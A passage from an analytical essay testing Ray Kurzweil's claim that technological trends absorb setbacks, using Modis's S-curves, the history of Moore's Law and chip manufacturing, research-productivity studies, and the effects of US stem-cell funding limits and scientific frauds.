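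Modis gives a reason to expect more setbacks as growth gets faster. He thinks society resists trends that threaten to run out of control. In the 1970s, nuclear power's share of the world's energy grew much more steeply than the shares of coal, oil and gas had earlier, and he suggests this pace provoked the opposition that slowed it. If he is right, setbacks are partly a response to growth, and Kurzweil can't treat them as random events that average out. But the evidence is thin, because Modis relies on a few cases he interpreted afterward, which is what Fish accuses Kurzweil of doing.

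### From chips to medicine

The best evidence Kurzweil's critics have concerns whether other fields follow the trend in chips. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says Kurzweil sees curves like Moore's Law everywhere, including in economic output and brain-scan resolution. A measure can improve this quickly without equally fast progress in what people want to use it for.

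Nordmann makes this point with the "lab on a chip", a device that performs many tests on a single drop of blood. Doctors already have more data about their patients than they can use. More tests will not help much without advances in physiology, pathology and other fields, and those advances do not follow from smaller devices. He makes a similar argument about brain-computer interfaces.

The drug industry's record supports him. Utopia or Dystopia's *The Flash Crash of Reality* describes "Eroom's Law", Moore's name spelled backward. The number of new drugs that regulators approve per billion dollars of research has halved about every nine years since 1950. That is a hundredfold fall over 60 years, while computing became vastly cheaper. The number of approvals is a crude measure, since one drug may save far more lives than another. But according to a HuffPost article, many new treatments improve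 health only slightly and at enormous cost, so counting each drug's benefit might not make the trend look much better.

One explanation comes from Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, who argues that even a superhuman intelligence would have to run experiments and build prototypes, which take time in the real world. For example, a new treatment might need five years of design and five years of following patients to see whether it works. If computers made the design a thousand times faster, it would take less than two days, but following the patients would still take five years, so the whole project would be only about twice as fast.

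Tuomi's history of the chip industry suggests another explanation. By the late 1960s, chipmakers' customers wanted a rapidly growing number of different specialized parts. Intel solved this problem with memory chips and microprocessors, which it could sell in huge numbers and which left most of the design work to the people who built systems and wrote software. A drug company can't do this, because it has to show what each new molecule does in the body before anybody will buy it.

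Nordmann also doubts that technology is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in that time. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime, from 1956 onward, had mattered much less. Readers replied that he had selected his inventions too, and one listed dozens of later ones, including heart pacemakers and magnetic resonance imaging. The mortality figure is much better evidence than either list because it measures a result that people care about. But it can't show a general slowdown, because a fall of 80 percent leaves far fewer deaths to prevent.

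### Ceilings and the complexity brake

The objection that forecasters leave out setbacks and accidental discoveries is different from the claim that growth must reach a limit. A trend can level off even if the record of it is complete, and a quantity can still have a long way to grow even if the data on it were badly chosen.

Modis holds that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling, and he tries to estimate how far away that ceiling is. The logistic curve falls visibly below the matching exponential once it reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling. Modis thinks a growing technology begins to affect society seriously at about this stage, and he places US oil production, world population and Moore's Law between 7 and 13 percent of their ceilings when they reached that stage. That would leave room for at most a 14-fold increase. He expected the number of transistors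 on a chip to increase no more than eightfold from 2012.

This was too low. Nvidia's largest graphics processors went from about 7 billion transistors in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022, an 11-fold increase. American internet use has also passed the 72 percent ceiling Modis gave it. His estimate depends on the assumption that a technology begins to matter only when it is near a tenth of its final level, and there is no obvious reason why that should be so.

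Fisher and Severini report Kurzweil's reply that he and Modis disagree only about when the curves will level off. But the two men also draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence. Kurzweil sees acceleration when each new stage of technology is shorter than the last. In Modis's model, the small S-curves get shorter as the large curve they form nears its ceiling. If a warehouse worker noticed that the product names on the boxes were changing three times as often as before, Modis would conclude that the underlying technology was about 87 percent exhausted. Measuring how much each stage adds would distinguish the two explanations, because stages near the ceiling also become smaller in Modis's model, whereas Kurzweil needs them to remain large.

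Modis also fitted an exponential and an S-curve to his 28 milestones. The exponential predicted the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve predicted the next in 2033 and another in 2078. The exponential forecast clearly failed. The S-curve doesn't do well either if the rise of generative AI counts as a milestone, since that happened roughly ten years earlier than predicted.

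Allen and Greaves make a different argument, which they call the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Progress can continue, but each step takes more work. Allen and Greaves thought that writing the software for a Singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and that the complexity brake would slow progress toward it.

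François Chollet, an AI researcher, explains in *The Singularity is not coming* how exponentially growing effort could produce steady progress. If each important discovery in a field takes twice as much work as the last, and the field's resources double every ten years, the field makes one such discovery every ten years.

There is some evidence for such a brake. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a society would have to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. In Kurzweil's model, rising spending on computation could make up for the loss. But if the spending only offsets the loss, the doubling time stops shrinking, and his dates for the 2040s depend on it continuing to shrink.

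Kurzweil replied to Allen in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, in October 2011, relying mainly on his argument from the small size of the genome. That argument puts an upper limit on how much information the brain's design contains, but it doesn't show that scientists can understand the design quickly, because even a short computer program can behave in ways that are very hard to work out.

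A better reply is that engineers may not need to understand the brain. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* objected that Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence. The success of language models supports this objection, because developers trained them on text without a detailed theory of human thought. The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience, but it has not held back AI the way Allen and Greaves expected.

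### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini criticize Modis as well as Kurzweil, arguing that both sides rely on assumptions about history as much as on technical facts. An S-curve suits a quantity with a natural maximum, such as the percentage of people who use the internet. Nobody knows whether technology as a whole has a maximum, so fitting an S-curve to it "assumes what it tries to explain".

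They describe the disagreement as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that slow further innovation. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If they grow at the same rate, progress is steady, and if innovations grow faster, progress accelerates toward a Singularity. Allen and Greaves expect bottlenecks to grow faster relative to innovations than Kurzweil does. There is no agreed way to count innovations or bottlenecks, so the model clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

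Fisher and Severini also separate people who think that AI will inevitably transform society from those who think it is only likely. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) places Kurzweil in the first group, saying that he offers his exponential trend as proof that the Singularity is coming. Unpredictable setbacks and discoveries are a much more serious problem for a claim of certainty than for a claim of likelihood, which can allow for them with a wider range of dates.

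Fisher and Severini say that science can't prove answers to the main questions in this debate, including how far ahead people can forecast technology and whether its growth will be exponential. That is too pessimistic about some of the claims. Researchers can measure whether a funding restriction delayed a line of research, or whether drug approvals rose as computing became cheaper. Their point applies much better to forecasts based on the whole history of the universe since the Big Bang, because the forecaster has to judge what counts as progress for every milestone, whether the curve drawn through them is an exponential or an S-curve. A chart of computer prices since 1939 requires few such judgments.

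## Whether Moore's Law itself absorbed setbacks

Chips offer the best test of whether a trend already includes its setbacks, because the trend is long and the records are good. In 1975 Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until about 1980, then double every two years. He expected the slowdown to come that late because he had seen promising laboratory work on charge-coupled devices, a new kind of memory chip. As Moore recalled in a 2003 talk to chip designers, random errors ruined those memories and the slowdown came immediately. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of components by 5.7 in five years, while annual doubling would have multiplied it by 32, so by 1980 chips were about five years behind his forecast.

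Moore said in the question session after his talk, according to Intel's *Keynote Transcript*, that he had changed the slope in 1975 "and nobody cared". A chart drawn today bends in 1975 instead of 1980 and looks just as smooth. Kurzweil's defenders are right that the data contain this setback, but anyone relying on the original forecast would have been off by five years.

### The end of Dennard scaling

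For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them ran no hotter. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed, or the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 of the old value. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area. C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while f can rise by a factor of 1.4, so each transistor uses half as much power. The chip has twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and gives off the same heat.

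This "Dennard scaling" ended around 2005 because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor designed for a very low voltage doesn't switch off completely, and the current that leaks through it rises exponentially as the switching voltage falls. If the operating voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks as before, each new transistor uses as much power as the old one, so doubling the number of transistors on a chip doubles the heat.

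Chipmakers responded by nearly giving up on higher clock speeds. *CPU DB*, a database of processor history by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, lists Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, as running at up to 740 kilohertz. By the end of 2004 Intel was selling one that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast, which is a doubling every 2.7 years. Another 20 years at that rate would have given more than 600 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached about 6 gigahertz.

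In 2003, it was hard to see this coming from the performance trend alone. In a talk that year, Moore showed a chart on which processor performance doubled about every 20 months and said it "shows no sign of decelerating". His next chart showed the power lost to leakage, which he called "a steep exponential", and he joked that he didn't want a kilowatt in his laptop.

Designers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, and later to build chips for particular kinds of work, such as graphics. These designs raise total calculations per second, but only for work that programmers can divide up. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast. Transistor density kept to its trend, while the speed of a single core fell far below its earlier trend.

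### Late light and a late process

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a step called lithography. Finer lines generally require a shorter wavelength. In 2003 factories used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (billionths of a meter). The planned successor, extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, has less than a tenth of that wavelength. Glass and air absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

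*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history by the Dutch manufacturer ASML, dates the first EUV images to the mid-1980s. *EUV lithography* (Yen) records that companies first used the technology for high-volume production in 2019. New Electronics quotes the head of the European arm of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, who in 2012 expected to fix the remaining problems within two years. That forecast was wrong by about five years. The main obstacle was the light source, which was too weak to process wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) quickly enough to pay for the machine.

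In the meantime, chipmakers kept using 193-nanometer light. They put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and they split the pattern across several exposures to print lines closer together than one exposure allowed. Density kept rising, but each extra exposure took time and could introduce defects, so the cost per transistor fell more slowly than it would have with a working EUV machine.

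This workaround directly hurt Intel's 10-nanometer process. According to an Intel executive's account in The Next Platform, the 2013 plan was to introduce the process in 2016 with 2.7 times the transistor density of the previous one. He admitted that the team "took on way too much risk in one step". In 2018 Intel postponed volume production to 2019. AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* explains that some features needed four, five or six exposures, and that too few of the finished chips worked. Intel had introduced the previous process in 2014, so a 2.7-fold gain in five years meant one doubling every three and a half years, compared with every 17 months under the original plan.

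A setback in one technology had therefore helped cause a setback in another, so the failures were not independent. This weakens Kurzweil's comparison with molecules in a gas.

While Intel struggled, buyers could still turn to other manufacturers. TSMC and GlobalFoundries announced volume production of 7-nanometer chips, which analysts quoted by Electronic Design considered close competitors to Intel's 10-nanometer chips. (The nanometer labels no longer describe the size of any part of a chip.) Intel's rival AMD had TSMC make its processors, and AMD's shares rose 7 percent in after-hours trading when Intel announced in July 2020 that its next process would also be late, Fortune (2020) reported.

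| Setback | Delay | Substitute | Density | Clock speed | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of Dennard scaling, about 2005 | Permanent for clock speed | Several cores, specialized chips | Kept its trend | Lost its trend | Kept falling |
| Late EUV lithography | About five years beyond the 2012 forecast | Older light with repeated exposures | Kept rising | Little effect | Fell more slowly |
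| Intel's 10-nanometer process | Three years | TSMC's 7-nanometer process | Intel fell behind, TSMC did not | Little effect | Higher for Intel while few chips worked |

There are now fewer substitutes for a company that falls behind. GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometer process later in 2018 because it cost too much, and ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. If TSMC now had a delay like Intel's, its customers would have far fewer alternatives.

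### Roadmaps and spending

The curve was smooth partly because companies used it as a schedule. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software in the same year, and a supplier who is ready early has nobody to sell to. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, Moore said that American companies had moved in fairly random directions until Japanese manufacturers took the trend as a plan and became "very formidable competitors". The American industry association then drew up roadmaps for staying on the curve and tried to get companies to commit the money. Each company also tried to move faster than the roadmap. By 2003 the roadmap allowed three years between generations, and Moore said that companies were taking two.

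Companies also kept spending on development during recessions. Intel cut a third of its workforce in 1974 and again in the mid-1980s, but Moore explained that a company has to develop new products to get out of a slump, because chip prices never recover enough to make the old ones profitable again. The industry could afford this spending because its revenue had grown 80-fold in 35 years.

In *The Law That's Not a Law* (Courtland, 2015), an interview with Moore at the age of 86, Moore says the law had "almost" come to drive the industry, a view close to Mollick's. The trend is no less real if so, but the smooth line is then evidence that companies agreed on a target, could measure whether they had met it, and could pay for it. A roadmap could not guarantee the result. Between 2005 and 2013, successive editions of the international roadmap pushed back their targets for the length of the transistor's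 gate, the part that switches it on and off, by three years and then by five.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that research productivity was falling across the economy. It also estimated that the doubling of chip density described by Moore's Law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

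They did not count people. As Bloom and colleagues explain in an earlier working paper, they added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers and divided it by the average income of male college graduates. This gives the number of "effective" researchers that the money could have hired, including money that went on equipment. For the output, they assumed that density had grown at a steady 35 percent a year since 1971, the rate that corresponds to a two-year doubling. Research productivity is

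growth rate of density ÷ effective researchers.

The doubling rate stayed the same from 1971 to 2014 while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by about 6.8 percent a year. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a research staff the size of 1971's would have needed about 36 years for one doubling when working on the chips of 2014.

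The 18-fold increase depends on which research spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues found an eightfold increase when they included only semiconductor research, which they estimated from each company's patents, and a 26-fold increase when they used a broader measure.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show how sensitive the estimate is to its assumptions. They start from the eightfold figure and assume that half of the remaining research had nothing to do with denser chips, that the average researcher's productivity had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level because talented people left for software, and that aging companies had become half as efficient. Under these assumptions, ideas for improving chips became twice as easy to find. But they chose the numbers to illustrate the point, and they think it implausible that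 a doubling took no more effort in 2014 than in 1971.

They also object to measuring ideas by percentage growth. If each idea added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. This is a fair objection to the paper's title, but it matters little for forecasting Moore's Law, which is itself a claim about percentage growth.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, points out another problem: the conclusion requires extra researchers to produce substantially more progress, which the data of Bloom and colleagues don't establish. The survey accepts that there may be independent reasons to believe it. If many of the researchers duplicated each other's work, the problems may not have become 18 times harder. Bloom and colleagues considered this possibility too. If progress rises only with the number of researchers to the power of three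 quarters, an 18-fold increase in researchers counts as about a ninefold increase in effort.

In the most recent answer, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked patents to census records for all American companies with employees and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They conclude that companies still find ideas as easily as before and that something else has slowed economic growth. But they did not study chip density, and an Asterisk article that largely sides with them calls Moore's Law perhaps the most compelling evidence that Bloom and colleagues have.

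Even if these criticisms hold, spending still rose. The chart of transistor counts includes every delay but leaves out this spending, so critics are right that it hides something important. Kurzweil's model does include growing spending, but he uses it to explain why progress should speed up. In chips, an 18-fold increase only kept the pace from falling. Another 43 years on the same terms would take more than 300 times the effort of 1971. In 2003 Moore extrapolated the growth of chip revenue and found that revenue would overtake world output in 2017, which he offered as proof that the growth had to slow down.

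### Moore's own view

Moore did not expect his law to hold indefinitely. In the 2003 talk he told the designers that no exponential is forever and added, "Your job is delaying forever." In a 2005 interview for the law's fortieth anniversary, he said that people push exponentials until "eventually disaster happens", and that he expected chips to reach a fundamental limit, set by the size of atoms, in 10 to 20 years.

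Moore cheerfully admitted that he was poor at predicting limits. He once thought the industry could not print lines finer than one micron (1,000 nanometers), and later put the limit at a quarter of a micron, but by 2003 factories were producing chips at 90 nanometers. He also calculated that insulating layers thinner than 100 nanometers would be too uneven to work, but silicon's chemistry turned out to form very even layers only a few nanometers thick. This was a piece of luck comparable to the accidental discovery that silicon's oxide could mask the silicon during manufacture. In 2015 he told Courtland that the limits "keep receding", though he expected the law to end within about a decade.

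Moore also doubted that a new technology would take over when silicon reached its limits, which is what Kurzweil's sequence of paradigms requires. More than $100 billion of research had gone into silicon chips by 2003, and he pointed out that a competing technology would have to match the result almost in one step. Silicon memory had replaced magnetic memory, but only after a huge investment in an industry that had previously received little.

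Moore said in 2008 that he was a skeptic about the Singularity and didn't think it likely "at least for a long time". Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project, attributes this to the complexity of the human brain. In the longer quotation in Future Timeline's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023)* (2023), Moore gives a different reason. He thought human development involved much more than intellect, such as the use of our hands, and that machines would not close this gap "even if we get them so they're intellectually more capable than humans". A machine like that would already meet Vinge's definition of the Singularity. Moore also said he didn't know why he felt as he did, so his doubt carries much less weight than his knowledge of chips.

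### Density, cost and price-performance in 2026

Whether Moore's Law still holds depends on what counts as a chip. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin, its main AI processor for 2026, has 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times as many as its 2022 processor, which is almost exactly a doubling every two years. But Rubin combines two pieces of silicon in one package, whereas the 2022 processor used one. Each piece has at most 168 billion transistors, so the number on a single piece has taken at least 3.7 years to double.

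Growth in density has slowed more. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometer process at the end of 2025, about two years after the improved version of its 3-nanometer process. TSMC estimates that the new process fits about 15 percent more transistors into the same area on a typical chip. At that rate, density would double in roughly ten years. This is only one generation, and it also cut power use by a quarter or more, but its density gain falls far short of the old trend.

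Cost per transistor may have stopped falling at the leading edge. In the 35 years before Moore's 2003 talk, the average price of a transistor fell from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar, halving every 19 months. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press estimates put the price of a 2-nanometer wafer 10 to 50 percent above that of a 3-nanometer one. With 15 percent more transistors on the wafer, each transistor would cost between 4 percent less and 30 percent more.

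Price-performance has held up better because designers keep finding ways to get more calculations from each transistor, for instance by using less precise numbers. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of chips for machine learning was improving by about 30 percent a year, a doubling every 2.6 years. This is much slower than the doubling every 16 months in Kurzweil's data for 2005 to 2023. Over 20 years, the first rate gives a factor of about 190 and the second more than 32,000. The computation that developers use to train AI models has grown even faster, largely because they are buying more chips.

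The next step in lithography, ASML's High-NA EUV machines, has already met resistance. These machines use larger optics to print finer lines. According to SPIE's *For EUV, high-NA hopefully arrives on time*, forecasters expected 2-nanometer chips to need them, and Intel planned to use them in production in 2025. TSMC made its 2-nanometer chips without them. SemiWiki reports that the machines work, but that a senior TSMC executive considers them too expensive for what they add. Moore had told Courtland that his law would end for technological reasons before economic ones, but here the economic obstacle came first. Samsung, TSMC and Intel still plan processes below 2 nanometers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*.

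The history of chips supports Kurzweil's claim that a trend can survive serious setbacks, but this trend depended on unusual conditions. The industry had money from each generation to pay for the next, a shared schedule, and usually another method or manufacturer when one failed. Fusion researchers, by contrast, have never had a first generation of commercial reactors whose sales could pay for a second.

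## Setbacks: what the stem-cell controversies did

Stem-cell research is a harder test than chipmaking of Kurzweil's claim that researchers find ways around obstacles. Unlike chipmakers, stem-cell researchers had no products to sell, and within a few years they faced a political dispute, a famous fraud and very difficult biology.

In November 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues announced that they had isolated human embryonic stem cells. They took the cells from five-day-old embryos that couples had donated after fertility treatment. Such cells keep dividing in a dish, and biologists call the descendants of one embryo's cells a cell line. Researchers hoped to turn the cells into replacement tissue, such as insulin-producing cells for people with type 1 diabetes or nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease. But removing the cells destroys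 the embryo, so many religious conservatives objected.

### The limits of August 2001

A 1996 US law bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so Thomson used money from a company, Geron. The Clinton administration decided that the law still allowed studies of the cells themselves if somebody else had paid to extract them. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, invited proposals for such work. President Bush put the proposals on hold early in 2001, and on August 9 he announced a compromise that let scientists use federal money to study existing cell lines, but not to make or study new ones.

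Calling this policy a ban, as people often do, is misleading. Researchers could still make new lines with private or state money wherever state law allowed it, and the Bush administration was the first to fund any research on human embryonic stem cells. The US health department (HHS) pointed this out in its fact sheet *Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2004), which put federal spending at $24.8 million in 2003, more than double the year before. Whether the policy was a setback depends on what it is compared with. It was more generous than what came before 1998, but less generous than scientists had expected under Clinton's guidelines.

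The policy also offered far fewer cell lines than the more than 60 Bush had promised. At a U.S. Senate hearing soon afterward, one speaker warned that many might be unusable and that ten organizations would control the supply. The NIH eventually registered 78 lines, but by July 2004, according to HHS, 16 had failed to grow and owners were distributing only 19. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013) gives the final number as 21.

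Parson (2004) reports in *After Tomorrow*, a chapter of a book on stem cells, that investigators wanted hundreds or thousands of lines worldwide. She also writes that none of the 78 lines could be used in patients, because the scientists who made them had grown them on mouse cells, which can carry viruses. She was wrong about at least two of them. In 2010, Geron used one of Thomson's original lines in the first human trial of an embryonic stem-cell treatment, and a Parkinson's treatment now in late-stage trials comes from another.

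The rules also made research more expensive, because a scientist who wanted to study newer lines and keep a federal grant had to run two separate laboratories, often with duplicate equipment.

### How much research the United States lost

Measuring the damage requires estimating what American scientists would have done without the limits. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to do this. They took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from a survey of stem-cell science that the NIH had finished in June 2001, two months before Bush's announcement. They then counted the later papers that cited these 16, year by year up to 2007, and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States.

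A falling American share would not prove much by itself, because other countries were catching up in many areas of science. Furman and colleagues therefore compared stem cells with RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. This field also took off in the United States in 1998 and seemed about as important in 2001, but it faced no political restrictions. It uses such different methods that stem-cell researchers could not easily move into it. In simplified form, the estimate is

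(growth of American citations ÷ growth of foreign citations, for stem cells) ÷ (the same ratio, for RNA interference).

Suppose foreign citations triple in both fields, while American citations triple in RNA interference but grow only 1.8-fold in stem cells. The result is 0.6, meaning that American stem-cell citations are 40 percent below their expected level even though they have nearly doubled. The full model also adjusts for the year and for each core paper's age and popularity.

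| Period | American output as a share of the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 49% |
| 2002–2003 | 41% |
| 2004–2007 | 71% |

From 2002 to 2007, output averaged 41 percent below what the comparison predicted. The gap was largest in 2003, at about 60 percent, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The recovery was uneven. Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities fell about 33 percent short on average but had almost fully recovered after 2003, while other American institutions fell 46 percent short and had not caught up by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped only in 2001. Few universities could raise as much money as Harvard, which got around the limits by founding a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had about $50 million in donations by 2006.

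The timing of the decline is a reason to treat the size of the shortfall with caution. The decline was already large in 2001, and Bush's announcement that August can hardly have caused it, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute that year's drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election. Even that explanation barely fits the timing, since many papers published in early 2001 must have been under way before anyone knew who had won.

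The result also depends on the field used for comparison. When Furman and colleagues used other stem-cell research instead of RNA interference, they found a significant American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could switch from human embryonic cells to mouse or adult cells. But switching would have raised American output in the other stem-cell fields and made the shortfall look larger. Since the shortfall was smaller, the dispute may have discouraged American stem-cell research in general, or something unrelated to the limits may have been reducing the American share.

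### Where the work went

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the limits had no significant overall effect on American research, apart from a brief lag in the early 2000s. They searched nearly 80,000 stem-cell articles and found 1,847 that reported research on human embryonic stem cells. Americans accounted for 34 percent of these, compared with 29 percent of other stem-cell articles over the same years and 34 percent of articles on RNA interference. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2012) also found no lasting fall in the American contribution, though there may have been a short delay after 2001.

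The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues counted publications through 2010, most of which appeared after the American recovery had begun. They found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells worldwide in the five years after Thomson's announcement, so even a severe early shortfall would hardly affect the total. The small number also suggests that many papers in the citation study mentioned Thomson's work but reported experiments on something else. Both studies show an early gap, but neither can measure how much an experiment that nobody did in 2002 would have mattered later.

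The research moved to places that would fund it. American states provided $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what the NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells the following year, and California and Massachusetts together produced 42 percent of American papers. But state money came too late to start the recovery, because the first state grants went out in December 2005. Private donors and foreign partners better explain the improvement in 2004. Almost 30 percent of the American papers had a foreign co-author, most often in a country with permissive rules.

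The limits most directly targeted the making of new cell lines, and the loss lasted longer there. Vakili and colleagues cite *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014), which found that American performance in this area fell by about 6 percent relative to the rest of the field. This was a small loss in a small area, which accounted for less than a tenth of all the papers.

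Stricter national rules did much more damage. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as constrained, including Germany, Italy and Japan, produced only 11 percent of the research on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 percent of other stem-cell research. If their share of the embryonic work would otherwise have been 28 percent too, they fell about 60 percent short over a decade. Countries with flexible rules produced 54 percent of the embryonic work and 43 percent of the rest. Research did get around the restrictions, as Kurzweil expected, but much less of it took place in the countries that imposed them.

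### One week

Kurzweil claimed that no biological technology had been "held up for one week." Counting each year equally, the American shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to about 2.9 years of expected output (0.51 + 2 × 0.59 + 4 × 0.29), nearly 150 times one week's output. Even if the limits caused only a tenth of that shortfall, they would have cut more than three months of expected output.

The loss to the world was smaller. Americans wrote about a third of the papers, so 2.9 years of American output is roughly one year of the world's. That is an upper estimate, because foreign laboratories made up part of the difference. The delay to research may have been shorter still, because if two groups would have found the same thing, stopping one of them might not delay the discovery.

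President Obama removed the limits on federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research on March 9, 2009, and by January 2013 the NIH had registered 200 stem-cell lines. Opponents sued, arguing that studying the cells was part of the same research as destroying the embryo. A federal judge provisionally agreed and blocked the funding for 17 days, from August 23 to September 9, 2010. The appeals court rejected the argument, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service.

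The disruption lasted longer than the order. Of 370 stem-cell scientists who answered a questionnaire, 50 said they were delaying work on embryonic cells and 34 said they were moving away from it, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. Scientists who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. Still, a scientist who expects the rules to change again has good reason not to build a laboratory around embryonic cells, even while funding is available.

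Kurzweil himself described a worse interruption in a memo on Edge, written after usable stem-cell lines had proved scarce. He complained that when one person dies in a gene-therapy trial, "all gene therapy research comes to a grinding halt." This complaint concerned safety and his earlier remark concerned ethics, but a halt delays research equally in either case. The weekly version of his claim is false. His 2005 version, that the restrictions had not significantly affected cell-therapy research, is too strong for the United States before 2004 but fairly close to true for the world as a whole.

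American policy remains unsettled. In January 2026 the NIH stopped funding research that uses fetal tissue from abortions. The new rule does not affect existing cell lines, but the agency's director said the NIH would soon ask for ideas to "reduce or potentially replace reliance on human embryonic stem cells", according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*.

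### Two frauds

Patients can reject tissue grown from a stranger's cells. One proposed solution was cloning. A scientist would replace the nucleus of a human egg with the nucleus of a patient's skin cell, let the egg develop for a few days, and extract stem cells that carried the patient's genes. In February 2004 Hwang Woo Suk of Seoul National University announced the first stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In May 2005 he said he could make them efficiently for individual patients.

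In December 2005, a co-author stated that the results in that year's paper were false, and in January 2006 the university found that Hwang had fabricated the 2004 results as well. Later genetic tests suggested that his first stem-cell line came from an unfertilized egg that had started dividing by itself, so he had apparently made something new without recognizing it.

For almost two years, other scientists believed that Hwang had solved a major problem. Parson's 2004 chapter treats his first result as established, and American scientists cited his work as evidence that their country was falling behind. A false result could make the American limits look more damaging than they were. Researchers in Oregon finally obtained human stem cells by cloning in 2013, nine years after Hwang's announcement. The fraud may have discouraged competitors and donors, but it can't explain most of the delay,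 because honest teams found human eggs very hard to work with.

The second fraud did less harm because scientists caught it faster. In January 2014 Haruko Obokata of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and her colleagues reported in two *Nature* papers that a brief bath in weak acid could turn ordinary mouse cells into stem cells. They called the process STAP. The method looked so easy that checking it took weeks, whereas checking Hwang's work required scarce human eggs. Almost nobody could make STAP work. Readers also found manipulated images, and the journal retracted both papers in July. Seven laboratories later reported 133 failed attempts, and investigators concluded that the supposed STAP cells were ordinary embryonic stem cells.

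### Reprogrammed cells

By the time cloning worked in humans, most scientists no longer needed it. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi at Kyoto University made mouse skin cells behave like embryonic stem cells. They had listed 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells and used viruses to carry all of them into skin cells. A few cells changed. The researchers then left out one gene at a time to see which ones mattered, and found that four were enough. They called the results induced pluripotent stem cells. ("Pluripotent" means able to become any tissue of the body.)

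In November 2007, Yamanaka's group and Thomson's did the same with human cells, each using a different set of four genes. MPR News' *Progress at the speed of science* (2007) reports a bioethicist's remark that Thomson had started the stem-cell debate and now appeared to have ended it.

This was a success for Kurzweil, who had predicted that scientists would learn to convert skin cells without using embryos. In the Edge memo he called for a "crash program" to do it. But he expected scientists to change one adult cell type directly into another by altering the cell's proteins, and he cited experiments in which American and Norwegian scientists had turned skin cells into nerve and immune cells. Those experiments did not lead to a standard method. Yamanaka instead returned skin cells to an embryo-like state, from which scientists could guide them to become other cell types.

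Biologists were less surprised by the result than by how easily Yamanaka got it. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, had already shown that an egg can reset the nucleus of an adult cell. Parson writes that even veteran biologists thought it possible in theory to return any cell to an embryonic state. But many distrusted reports that someone had done it, and one joked that if cells could change type so freely, people would not hold their shape. A forecaster in 2004 could reasonably have expected reprogramming eventually, but few would have expected four genes to be enough or the mouse result to come within two years.

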